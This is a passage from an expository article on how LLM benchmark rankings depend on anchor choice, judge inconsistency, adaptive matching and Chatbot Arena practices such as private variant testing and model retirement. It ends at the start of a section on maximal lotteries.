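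Published scores on the same benchmark can therefore come from different sampling settings. For AlpacaEval 2, Xiao and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 for the Llama models, 0.7 for the basic Mistral model and 0.5 for the instruction-tuned one. The Olmo 3 developers used 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. Pan and colleagues used 1.0 with beam search, which keeps several candidate partial answers as the model writes. A model that wins when all models share one temperature may lose when each uses its own best temperature.

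## How much does the choice of baseline model change a ranking?

Some benchmarks compare every model with the same opponent, called an anchor. The anchor in AlpacaEval 2 is GPT-4 Turbo, so the AlpacaEval 2 win rates in the studies of preference data all measure how often a model beats GPT-4 Turbo. The first version of AlpacaEval used an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, originally had 500 prompts and used GPT-4-0314 as its anchor, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, an online table of its results.

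Comparing every model with a single baseline, or anchor, takes far fewer judgments than comparing every pair of models. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, count m × n × (n − 1) judgments to compare every pair of n models on m prompts. They show each pair in both orders because an AI judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. An anchor cuts the total to about m × n. Even in a single order, comparing all 22 models in one study on 750 prompts takes 173,250 judgments, against about 16,500 with an anchor. Adding a 23rd model then takes 750 more judgments with the anchor and 16,500 more without it.

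An anchor also has an advantage that has nothing to do with cost. Nobody can reverse two models by adding copies of a third, because the third model never meets them. But the order now depends entirely on one opponent. The 100 judges from earlier prefer A to B by 60%, A to C by 55% and B to C by 70%, and each choice of anchor gives a different ranking:

| Anchor | Win rates against the anchor | Ranking |
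|---|---|---|
| A | C 45%, B 40% | A, C, B |
| B | A 60%, C 30% | A, B, C |
| C | B 70%, A 55% | B, A, C |

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these results doesn't help, because it leaves the models other than the anchor in the same order. Each of them has been compared only with the anchor, so its score depends on that one win rate.

### Twenty-two anchors and five judges

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect for real models, using 22 models' answers to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0 (500 difficult user queries and 250 creative writing tasks). Five AI judges each compared every pair of models on every prompt, making 866,250 judgments. The researchers could then treat any of the 22 models as the anchor, rank the models from its comparisons alone, and check the result against both the Bradley-Terry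 ranking from all pairs and Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

To measure agreement, they used Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 when they order half of the pairs differently.

With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the best anchor was Google's Gemma 3 27B, at 0.957, and the worst was OpenAI's o3, at 0.818. The average was 0.901. Of the 231 pairs among the 22 models, 5 were in the wrong order using Gemma as the anchor and 21 were using o3. Agreement with the human voters' ranking was much lower and varied more, from 0.581 for Qwen3 32B (21% of pairs in a different order) to 0.324 for o3 (34%).

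| Judge | Best anchor, against all pairs | o3 as anchor, against all pairs | Best anchor, against humans | o3 as anchor, against humans | All pairs, against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 | 0.495 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 | 0.514 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 | 0.429 |
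| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 | 0.333 |

o3 was the worst anchor for every judge on both measures. It was also the strongest model in DeepSeek-v3's all-pairs ranking, so a developer who wanted to compare everything with the best model available would have picked it.

Agreement with human voters is a less reliable guide to the best anchor. With DeepSeek-v3, six anchors produced rankings that matched human voters better than the all-pairs ranking did. One of them, Qwen3 235B, was second-best at matching human voters but third-worst at matching the all-pairs ranking. Some of the differences among the middling anchors are probably due to chance.

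Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. In the table, the gap between o3 and the best anchor is 0.16 to 0.30 against humans, while the gap between the best and worst judges is 0.18 when each compares all pairs. A range over 22 anchors will tend to be wider than a range over five judges, but the standard deviations are also similar, at 0.04 to 0.07 among anchors and about 0.07 among judges.

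In a smaller replication on AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 models and DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the worst anchor was a weak model, Falcon 40B. It scored 0.600, with 11 of the 55 pairs of models in the wrong order. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B each scored 0.964, with one pair in the wrong order. The study's two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, the kind of model AlpacaEval 2 uses as its anchor, scored 0.891 and 0.782.

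### Why very strong and very weak anchors do worst

Tau is highest for anchors in the middle of the ranking and falls toward both ends. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. With o3 as the anchor, these prompts do little to separate the other models, because they all lost to it.

If the judge can only declare a win or a loss, a prompt separates two models only when one beats the anchor and the other loses to it. When k of n models beat the anchor, the prompt separates k × (n − k) of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 21 models, a prompt on which ten beat the anchor separates 110 of the 210 pairs. If only one wins, the prompt separates 20 pairs, and if none wins, it separates none. A weak anchor also separates few pairs, because nearly every model beats it.

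Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. An anchor's informativeness is the share of informative cases over all prompts and all pairs of models. It ranged from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3 Mini. Their judges also distinguished clear wins and losses from slight ones, so two models that both lost to o3 could still get different verdicts. Informativeness accounted for 59% of the variation in tau among the anchors, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge who flipped a coin would make about half of all cases informative.

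Uninformative prompts make a benchmark effectively smaller. Suppose one model does better than another on a share p of their informative prompts. The standard formula for a one-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, requires

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

informative prompts. Dividing n by the anchor's informativeness gives the total number of prompts:

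| Share of informative prompts that the better model wins | Informative prompts needed | Total with a 61% anchor | Total with a 45% anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard-v2.0's 750 prompts are therefore enough to detect a 60% edge with any of these anchors, but too few to detect a 55% edge with even the best one. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each win, needs somewhat fewer prompts. In a simulation with 54% informative prompts, it needed 930 prompts to detect the 55% edge, compared with 1,143 for the simpler test.

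Gao and colleagues saw the same weakness in practice. They ranked 18 models with several AI judges and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. For almost every judge, agreement fell sharply when only closely matched pairs of models were counted. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by about 0.25 for pairs within roughly 40 Arena points of each other. A 40-point gap predicts that the better model will win 56% of the time.

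Adding prompts doesn't always correct a ranking based on a bad anchor. Suppose an anchor beats both A and B on 500 prompts, and A's answer is better than B's on all of them. On another 250 prompts, A beats the anchor 125 times and B beats it 150 times. B ranks higher, with a win rate of 20% to A's 17%. But if A and B were compared directly, A would win 600 of the 750 comparisons even if B won 150 of those 250. Comparisons with the anchor miss A's advantage on the first 500 prompts, and a larger benchmark with the same mix would give the same result. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the number of prompts with DeepSeek-v3 as judge, the average anchor's ranking agreed with humans as well as the all-pairs ranking did at about 600 prompts, but o3's still agreed far less at 750.

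### Cycles in AI judges' verdicts

The judge in that example is consistent on every prompt. A different problem arises when a judge's preferences form a cycle. If a judge prefers A to B, B to the anchor and the anchor to A, comparing each model with the anchor ranks B above A, even though A beats B directly.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles among 20 models on AlpacaEval's instructions. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities the judge gave to each answer. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts for three models of very different quality and on 8.5% for three similar ones. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of prompts, whichever models it compared.

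Most of these cases aren't full cycles. If a judge prefers A to B with 52% probability and B to C with 52% probability, both results count as ties. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly would then prefer A to C with 54% probability, which counts as a win and so as a violation. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie rule, the rates fell to between 0.2% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and to 2.0% or less for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

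Position bias seems to cause many of the violations. For the three similar models, GPT-4-Turbo picked the same answer in both orders in all three comparisons on 217 prompts. Its verdicts violated transitivity on only one of those prompts, compared with 67 of the other 588. Position bias may not have caused all of these violations, because answers of similar quality make both order effects and ties more likely. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before deciding made its verdicts less dependent on order, but raised the number of violations from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist of criteria only reduced the number from 68 to 64. *ELSPR* (2025) instead proposes removing inconsistent preferences from the data used to train AI judges.

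When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, averaging over hundreds of prompts removed all cycles among the 20 models Xu and colleagues compared. When it judged each pair only once, in a random order, there was one cycle: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

The choice of anchor still changed the ranking. When each of the 20 models served as the anchor, only four models kept the same rank throughout, and any two rankings put an average of 61% of models in the same position. (This is a strict test, since one swap between neighbours moves two models.) The changes came from inconsistent margins of victory, not from cycles between models, which did not occur. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

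### A better anchor, several anchors or all pairs

The remedy that takes the least compute is to keep one anchor but choose it from the middle of the ranking. With DeepSeek-v3 as judge, replacing o3 with Gemma 3 27B would cut misordered pairs from 21 to 5 without adding comparisons. Gao and colleagues also tried each of their 18 models as the anchor and found that, for most strong judges, stronger anchors produced rankings that agreed less with Chatbot Arena.

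A developer doesn't know in advance which models will rank in the middle, but a small pilot can give a good idea. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated each anchor's informativeness from 10 prompts. The estimates had a correlation of at least 0.86 with the full results, and the best and worst models were consistently among the three least informative anchors. Testing every pair of 22 models on 10 prompts takes 2,310 judgments.

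Adding more anchors also helps, since using every model as an anchor gives the all-pairs ranking. But each extra anchor requires as many judgments as the first. A single randomly chosen anchor already averaged a tau of about 0.9, so avoiding an extreme anchor provides much of the improvement that using several would. Gao and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of judgments, using more prompts gave better rankings than making more comparisons on each prompt.

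Comparing every pair of models removes the need for an anchor, but it matches human voters little better than a reasonable anchor does. Xu and colleagues compared all pairs and got a tau of 0.863 with Chatbot Arena, up from 0.821 for AlpacaEval's usual ranking. Among 20 models, that is 13 misordered pairs instead of 17. Both rankings corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. Adding that correction to AlpacaEval's usual ranking had fixed 18 pairs, compared with 4 from removing the anchor. In Gao and colleagues' tests on Arena-Hard, comparing all pairs did slightly better than a GPT-4-0314 anchor with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge (0.843 against 0.817) and slightly worse with GPT-4o (0.804 against 0.826). An all-pairs ranking also depends on average win rates, so adding near-duplicate models can still change the winner.

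### Choosing opponents as the results come in

Adaptive matching spends judgments on the pairs whose order is still in doubt. Xu and colleagues propose a method called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, which adds one model at a time:

1. Compare the new model with a randomly chosen model that already has a rank.
2. Refit the Bradley-Terry scores.
3. Compare the new model with the one whose score is now closest, leaving out opponents it has already met.
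4. Repeat until it has met about log₂(M) opponents, where M is the number of ranked models.

A newcomer to a list of 20 would meet five opponents, and a newcomer to a list of 400 would meet nine. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full round-robin did, and better than AlpacaEval's. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar tournament, in which each of nine models met four others of similar rank. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena's, but the models also debated each other before a panel of AI judges, so the agreement can't be attributed to the matching alone.

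In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) also choose the prompts. They rank models with a sorting algorithm, which compares two models at a time. For each comparison, the evaluator starts with an evidence score of 1 for each model and updates both scores after every vote. The evaluator stops when one score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of naming the wrong winner at or below 5%. To choose the prompts, they use a language model to predict which ones are likely to produce a clear preference. The full method also tolerates more errors on pairs that are nearly tied or take a lot of resources to settle.

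The method was tested by replaying existing votes. On a dataset of human votes from Chatbot Arena's operators, covering 46 models, it used 9.7% of the data and produced a ranking that agreed with 61.0% of the votes. A Bradley-Terry fit to all the data agreed with 62.6%, and no ranking could have exceeded 63.7%. On two other datasets, the method used 7% and 22% of the data, and its agreement with the votes was within half a percentage point of the full fit's.

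These savings bring back some dependence on the comparison set. The votes in these datasets contained cycles, and the order in which a sorting algorithm puts the models in a cycle depends on which pairs it checks. With high probability, the method produces the order that the same algorithm would have produced without judging errors, but a different starting order could change the result. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry scores fitted to adaptively chosen matches also need a correction for uneven vote counts, like the one Arena uses. Reweighting can't correct for pairs that had no chance of being matched.

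### When a single baseline is the right choice

A single baseline is the right choice when the question is about that baseline. A developer who wants to know whether a new training method improves on the existing one can measure the win rate between the two. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against comparing two other methods by how each did against the baseline.

Comparing three models through an outside anchor takes three judgments per prompt, the same number as comparing all three pairs directly. With four or more models, a researcher who has only a few specific questions, such as whether a cheaper version of a method beats the standard one, can compare just the relevant pairs. An anchor saves the most judgments on a full leaderboard. For that use, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a mid-ranked model as the anchor, checking the choice on a small sample, and publishing the anchor's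 informativeness with the results.

A baseline model that starts in the middle of the ranking won't stay there as stronger models arrive. In Stanford AIMS Lab's table, OpenAI's o1-mini scores 0.79 out of 1 against GPT-4-0314. Win rates against different baselines aren't comparable, so an operator who replaces the baseline has to judge every older model again.

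## How do opponents and extra model variants move scores on public leaderboards?

Comparing each model with many opponents avoids relying on a single anchor, but someone still decides which models to include, how often to compare them and for how long. On a public leaderboard, the competing companies make some of these decisions. A company can test several versions of a model and publish only the best score, and its similar models can also join the pool of opponents. The operator decides how often each model appears in matches and when to retire it.

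Much of the evidence comes from a dispute over Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 public models from 42 companies and labs. They also collected 5,864 battles of their own between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who they were, which let them trace models that companies were testing before release. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these battles didn't affect the scores.

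The researchers traced 27 unreleased variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that read images. These counts are approximate, because a model can give the wrong answer when asked who made it, and 14 models never gave a usable answer. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena is defending its own product.

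### How much does the best of several scores gain?

Suppose a company submits N identical copies of a model. Each copy's measured score is the model's true score plus a random error, because different people vote on different prompts. Let F(x) be the chance that one measured score is at most x. The chance that all N are at most x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1. The best score is therefore higher on average than a typical one, by

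gain = integral over all x of (F(x) − F(x)^N)

This is zero only if the scores contain no error or N is 1.

The gain from testing many copies of a model shrinks as each copy gets more votes. After n votes between two equally strong models, the difference in their scores has a standard error of 2/√n, or about 347/√n on Arena's scale. Singh and colleagues use this as the error in each variant's score, which comes to 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. If the errors follow a normal curve, the highest score among 50 copies averages 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above the true score. Singh and colleagues get 18 points because they use √(2 ln N), which is an upper limit on that average.

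Arena ran its own simulation in reply and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, calls the differences between 50 identical submissions negligible. The two sides roughly agree on the size of the gain but disagree about whether it matters. In the November 2026 table, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth, so 11 points could move a model several places near the top.

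Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the researchers had left out the margins of error, which were ±27 for one copy and +18/−22 for the other. Arena also gives the lower score as 1054.

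Arena is right that this gap is within the noise. If those are 95% margins, two identical copies would differ by about 14 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But the same noise lets a company raise its published score by submitting several copies and publishing the best result. With these margins, publishing the higher of two scores would add about 7 points on average. Singh and colleagues correctly repeated in their conference slides that submitting identical copies can raise a score, but this doesn't show that Arena's margins are too narrow.

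Arena also says that the gain disappears as new users vote on the published model. Suppose luck has added 14 points to a score based on 3,000 votes. If 3,000 new votes came in after the company had made its choice, they would reduce the effect of luck to about 7 points, and a total of 27,000 new votes would reduce it to about 1.4. A popular model therefore loses the gain fairly soon, but a model that gets few votes after its release can keep much of it.

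### What if the variants really differ?

Companies have little reason to submit identical copies. Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate models that do better on different tasks, and it has to choose one. Singh and colleagues therefore also consider variants whose true scores differ. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, one of the values they use, the gain from picking the best measured score divides as follows:

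| Variants tested, 3,000 votes each | Gain if identical (all luck) | Real gain if they differ | Luck if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 points | 29 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 38 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 43 points | 4 points |

Most of the gain now comes from choosing a model that Arena's users actually prefer. More votes would remove only the part due to luck.

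The real gain depends on how much the variants differ, and Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of other companies' private variants. Their simulation draws scores from a normal distribution centred on 1200. The paper's summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but an appendix gives 50 points from 20. These results can't come from the same distribution, because the expected gain grows with the number of variants. The first would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, so neither result measures the actual gain on its site.

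The only real example of different variants is a pair of Aya-Vision-32B models, both strong final candidates on Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. With a 38-point gap, users would be expected to prefer the higher-scoring model 55% of the time. If the margins of error were similar to those for the smaller model's copies, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. Part of the gap is therefore probably real, but one pair can't show how much variants usually differ.

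Arena defends publishing the best of several tested variants, saying that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues reply with a simulation in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because only the weaker family's maker can test several variants. Suppose company A's variants average 1190 and company B's average 1200, both with a standard deviation of 20. If A tests ten and publishes the top scorer, while B submits one at random, A's published model will have a true score of about 1219 on average. Usually, Arena's users would prefer it to B's and the leaderboard would rank the two published models correctly. But a reader who concluded that A generally builds better models would be wrong.

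Unequal access to testing would make this more of a problem. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs, and say they learned that companies were testing multiple variants only after asking Arena about something else. Arena says its rules on unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and any company may submit as many variants as the site has room for. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. These accounts could both be true, since a company may be allowed to test several variants without knowing it. Arena has promised to state this permission explicitly, which suggests that its earlier wording didn't make it clear. Pre-release testing was common by spring 2025, when Arena had run more than 300 such tests and evaluated over 400 public models.

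### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in its conference abstract that one company tested 27 private variants and then made one public, which ranked second. If 27 identical models each received 3,000 votes, luck alone would be expected to add only about 13 points to the best one's score.

Arena had ranked a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta had customized this version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said it would add the version Meta had put on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

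More votes would have made the experimental version's score more precise, but they would not have solved this problem, because people who downloaded the ordinary version got a different model.

### Do similar models help each other as opponents?

Extra variants can also affect a ranking without anyone hiding a score. Because Arena's ranking follows average win rates over the whole list, a company's weaker models can help its best one rank higher.

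Suppose that A and B lead a list of 100 models, with average win rates of 70.2% and 70.0%. B's maker adds several slightly weaker versions of B. B beats each of them 60% of the time, but A beats each only 55% of the time. Across 100 opponents, A's lead totals 20 percentage points, and each new version reduces it by 5. Four versions produce a tie, and the fifth puts B ahead. On a list of 427 models, B would need 18 versions to overcome the same 0.2-point lead.

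*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on benchmarks that rank models by their mean win rate. That work found that someone could raise a model's rank by evaluating many slightly weaker models alongside it.

Meta's 27 private variants may not have had this effect on Arena, whose public leaderboard lists only released models. Singh and colleagues also found that Arena's published data seem to exclude battles with private models. Closely similar released models do count, however, such as the two settings of Claude Opus 4.6 on the text leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2025 the image leaderboards also listed versions of Seedream 4 separately because different companies hosted them.

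Arena removes battles in which a model is paired with itself, which can happen when the site briefly runs one model through two connections. But it doesn't remove battles between different settings or versions of a model. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Arena, in its reply, measured how much these near-duplicates change the public ranking.

### What do unequal sampling rates change?

Arena doesn't give every model the same number of battles. Singh and colleagues define a model's sampling rate as the share of a day's battles in which it appears, and compare the highest rate reached by any model from each company. This was 34% each for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. If the roughly 38 public models still active in spring 2025 had shared the battles equally, each would have appeared in about 5% of them.

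Each of these rates comes from a single day's sample of 100 to 204 battles. OpenAI's 34% is 34 appearances in 100 battles, and Google's is 52 in 152. Google had many models in the sample, which gave it more chances of an unusually high rate, just as a company with many variants has more chances of a lucky score. But the large differences are real, because a true rate of 5% would almost never produce 52 appearances in 152 battles.

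These figures don't show that Arena simply favoured certain companies. OpenAI's 34% came from GPT-4.5 on the day after the date in its name, while its older GPT-4o mini never exceeded 4.4%. Arena says it gives the best models extra matches to improve the site for users, whoever made the models, and it has also promoted new models. But the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B was new in March 2025 and reached only 3.3% that month. Singh and colleagues recommend choosing the pairs of models whose results would reduce uncertainty most, a method Arena's developers had proposed.

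Unequal sampling mainly affects how precise the scores are. Because Arena reweights the votes, playing a strong opponent more often doesn't in itself lower a model's score. But a model with ten times as many votes has a margin of error about a third as wide. Models that Arena rarely samples take longer to get a reliable rank, and chance results in their early votes affect their scores for longer.

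More matches also give a company more data, because a company that runs its own model for Arena receives the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Extra variants also bring in more data. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three.

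Arena disputed part of this count, putting the share for open models at 40.9% rather than 8.8%. The gap comes mostly from different definitions of "open". The paper's 8.9% covers only 41 fully open-source models, and adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

To test whether Arena data would help a company, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. GPT-4o judged each version's answers on Arena-Hard against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

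| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain the paper reports. Arena fairly objects that this doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself, because Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge. The experiment still shows that data from Arena's users can greatly improve a model's results on similar prompts, some of which recur from month to month. It doesn't show that the improvement is limited to Arena, because a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect better conversation.

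### Can retiring one model change the order of the others?

Arena can't keep every old model in its battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. They call all 205 "silently deprecated", but their breakdown by licence type implies that this total includes some of the 47. Arena would then have dropped about 170 without notice. Altogether, 80% of proprietary models had become inactive, compared with about 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones.

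A retired model keeps its old votes. This causes no bias if voters and prompts stay the same, but on Arena they change. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and mathematics and coding prompts also became more common. The score of a retired model that is good at Russian does not benefit from the increase in Russian prompts.

Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. The first half of the battles mostly used task 1, and the second half mostly used task 2. On task 1, model D beat B 10% of the time and C 30% of the time. On task 2, it beat B 80% of the time and C 90% of the time. D stayed in throughout one version of the simulation and was removed halfway through the other.

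The win rates that they chose show why the order changed. The table assumes that each half contains only one task and that every pair counts equally:

| | A's average win rate | B's | C's | D's | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D plays throughout | 57.5% | 55.8% | 41.7% | 45.0% | A, B, D, C |
| D retires halfway | 54.2% | 67.5% | 51.7% | 26.7% | B, A, C, D |

When D retires, B and C avoid an opponent that would now beat them, and they keep their earlier wins against it. A misses matches on task 2, where it would have beaten D even more often. So A and D each fall one place, and B and C each rise one. Rankings in the researchers' simulation moved in the same directions. These shifts happen because all of D's matches come from the earlier period. Arena's reweighting wouldn't prevent them, because it corrects for how often each pair meets, and the pairs in the table already have equal weight.

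The researchers chose unusually large reversals for their simulation, so it shows that retiring models can change a ranking but not how often this happens. When LMSYS put the retired March release of GPT-4 back into battles, its win rate stayed about as high as before.

Retiring models can also leave too few links between models. A fit has finite scores only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. If two groups have no matches between them, the votes can't determine their relative positions. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models with known scores. The fit ranked all seven correctly when every pair could meet, but misplaced four when only a few pairs could.

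The simulated results followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so these errors came from too little information about some comparisons. A long chain of opponents makes an estimate less precise, because the error at each link adds to the total. With 900 direct votes between two models of similar strength, the 95% margin on their score difference is about ±23 points. Spreading those votes evenly over three links, through two other models of similar strength, widens the margin to about ±68. Singh and colleagues warn that Arena's list could split into separate groups, but they don't show that it has.

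New kinds of battle can also change the conditions. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles between two randomly chosen models. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Voters also tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added terms to its Bradley-Terry fit to correct for both biases. Models retired before the experiment began in March 2026 have no votes from these battles.

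### What do Arena's rules allow now?

Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026 addresses some of these criticisms. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the main rules and extends them to agent mode, in which models carry out tasks. The rules differ for released and unreleased models.

- **Released models.** Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test or keep the score off the leaderboard.
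- **Unreleased models.** A company can test several variants under anonymous labels, as far as the site's capacity allows. Arena sends it the results privately, and the company can withdraw a variant before the test is finished.
- **Preliminary scores.** If a company releases a model after an anonymous test, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes.
- **Early releases.** Arena can publish a score shortly before a model's public release. The company must confirm in writing that the two models are identical and release the model within two weeks. If the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test it again.
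- **Pairing.** At least 20% of battles are between two public models. The rest need only one, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model.
- **Retirement.** Arena may retire a model that is no longer available, has a newer version, or costs more than several strictly better models. It now keeps a public list of retired models.

The preliminary label addresses the part of a selected score that is due to luck. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to use such a label only when a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The rule it introduced in September 2025 covers every model with an anonymous test, but doesn't specify how many new votes are enough or whether the earlier votes still count after Arena removes the label. If they do, some of the luck remains in the score. Arena can exclude old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated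 Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

The rules on early releases address what went wrong with Llama 4 Maverick, but they don't limit selection among variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every tested variant's score and to cap how many variants a company can test at a time, such as at three. The current policy includes neither measure, so readers of the leaderboard still can't tell how many variants a company chose its model from.

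Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing in a match, but Arena can still adjust this to protect the leaderboard or improve the site for users. The April version's example was extra matches for new or leading models. The later version leaves out the example but still allows adjustments.

One of the retirement rules depends partly on the scores. If a model gets a low score early on through bad luck, more of its rivals will seem strictly better, so it is more likely to be retired. Once retired, it can't recover through new votes.

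### How few votes can change first place?

Private testing and retirement affect which votes exist. Huang and colleagues studied how much a ranking depends on the votes already collected. For a closely ranked pair of models, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between the two scores. They then removed the votes that, by this estimate, did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the scores to check whether the order changed.

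Removing two of the 57,477 human votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). The researchers had GPT-5.1 review the answers, and it judged both votes unusual. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

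As with Elo ratings, the further a result is from the expected one, the more it moves the scores, so unexpected losses have the most influence. Even so, removing two such losses from a model's 5,000 matches would typically raise its score by less than half a point. The two GPT-4 models must therefore have been almost exactly tied.

Other rankings needed larger changes:

| Dataset | Votes or matches removed to change first place | Share of the total |
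|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench is more stable, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators. But it also has only six models, so its top two may just be further apart. The basketball result shows that a close contest can depend on a few results even outside AI and without careless voters.

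These are the most damaging votes the method could find. Losing two random votes would almost never change first place. Arena's own data cleaning gives some idea of the effect of less targeted removal. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently to all votes, including the filter for battles in which a model revealed its identity. It reported minimal changes in the rankings, but said scores could change more for models with few votes.

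## Which scoring methods resist duplicates, and what do they give up?

The region-based weights for reward models depend on a measure of distance between texts. Another family of methods uses only the results of comparisons. These methods treat scoring as a game in which players pick candidates, and they count two candidates as copies if both do equally well against every opponent.

### Maximal lotteries

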